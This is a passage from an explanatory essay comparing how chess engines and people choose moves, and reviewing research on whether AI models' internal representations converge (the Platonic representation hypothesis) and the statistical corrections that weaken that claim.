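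Machines don't share these limits to the same degree. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, about 240 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. Programmers can add processors when a machine needs more computation, and they need only minutes to copy everything a network has learned.

Machines also have limited computation, which can push them towards some of the same solutions as people. Stockfish, for example, became selective because even a very fast program can't search everything. But limiting an existing engine's search does not make it choose moves like a weaker person, perhaps because its developers designed it for a fast computer. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, which would be a better test. If Griffiths is right, programs designed for these tournaments should rely more on methods such as dividing a position into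 parts.

### Do different systems converge?

Systems that face the same problem may also have to learn some of the same things, as AlphaZero did when it learned to represent material and king safety. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader convergence. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* holds that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the idea is that pictures and text both reflect the same world, so good models of either should come to represent its structure.

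To test this, researchers give one model a set of pictures and another model the captions. Each model turns each item into a long list of numbers, and similar items get similar lists. For a photograph of a beagle, for example, the researchers find the ten other pictures with the most similar lists in the first model, then the ten other captions with lists most similar to the beagle caption's in the second. If four of those captions belong to pictures in the first group, the models' agreement for the beagle is 0.4. The average over all the items is a *local* measure of how similar the models are. *Global* measures compare the whole pattern of relationships among the items.

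Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can seem alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The first is the length of the lists. For global measures, the similarity expected by chance rises roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the lists and n is the number of items. For the local measure, it is

k / (n − 1),

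where k is the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is only 1 per cent, however large the models are.

The second reason is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. A pair of 12-layer models gives 144 comparisons, while a pair of 48-layer models gives 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a good match by luck.

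To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers, to see how high unrelated representations could score. After the correction, the trend towards greater global similarity largely disappeared, but significant local agreement remained. The models' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

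Whether convergence is only local is not yet clear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match across layers can by itself remove the global trend, so they consider the question open.

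Even strong convergence in representations would not show that the models share a computational strategy. Leela's network represents a position the same way whether Leela plays the network's first choice or uses the network to guide a search of 400 simulations, yet these are different ways to choose a move. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to account for how systems use their representations in particular tasks.

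The source of the agreement is also uncertain. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier research attributed convergence partly to shared training data and objectives. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so models of pictures and text may agree partly because both have learned what people notice. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned from its own games, but those games all had the same rules and goal.

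### What a closed game can show

Grandmasters, Stockfish and Leela all play chess extremely well by different methods, so high competence does not always require one particular strategy. It is harder to say whether other kinds of problem can also be solved well by different methods, because chess has features that most problems lack.

A chess program can compute exactly what each legal move will do to the board. It can therefore search millions of positions, play millions of practice games and, for endgames with few pieces, build a table of the best moves in every position. A doctor can't try every treatment on a copy of the patient. Some strategies that work in chess may be impossible where nobody can predict the results of an action this precisely, so judging from chess may lead us to overestimate how many ways there are to be competent.

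Chess may also exaggerate convergence, because serious players all want the same result and so have reason to notice the same things. In a forest, someone who wants timber has reason to notice different things from someone who wants a place to walk. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that research on convergence has concentrated on static data such as images and text, and has hardly examined models that predict the effects of actions. Those models would be more relevant to systems with different goals.

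Plaat describes the ability to play games of strategy as one kind of intelligence. The rules of chess define what the pieces can do and what counts as winning, so players never have to decide what problem to solve. Sloman was interested in whole minds, which may differ in what they perceive and want as well as in how they choose an action. We can learn about only a small part of that variety by comparing chess players.

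Developers of chess programs borrowed ideas from one another and kept whatever won on the computers they had, so their programs are not a random sample of possible players either. If few strong programs plan the way McCarthy thought people do, that may only be because other methods were easier to improve.
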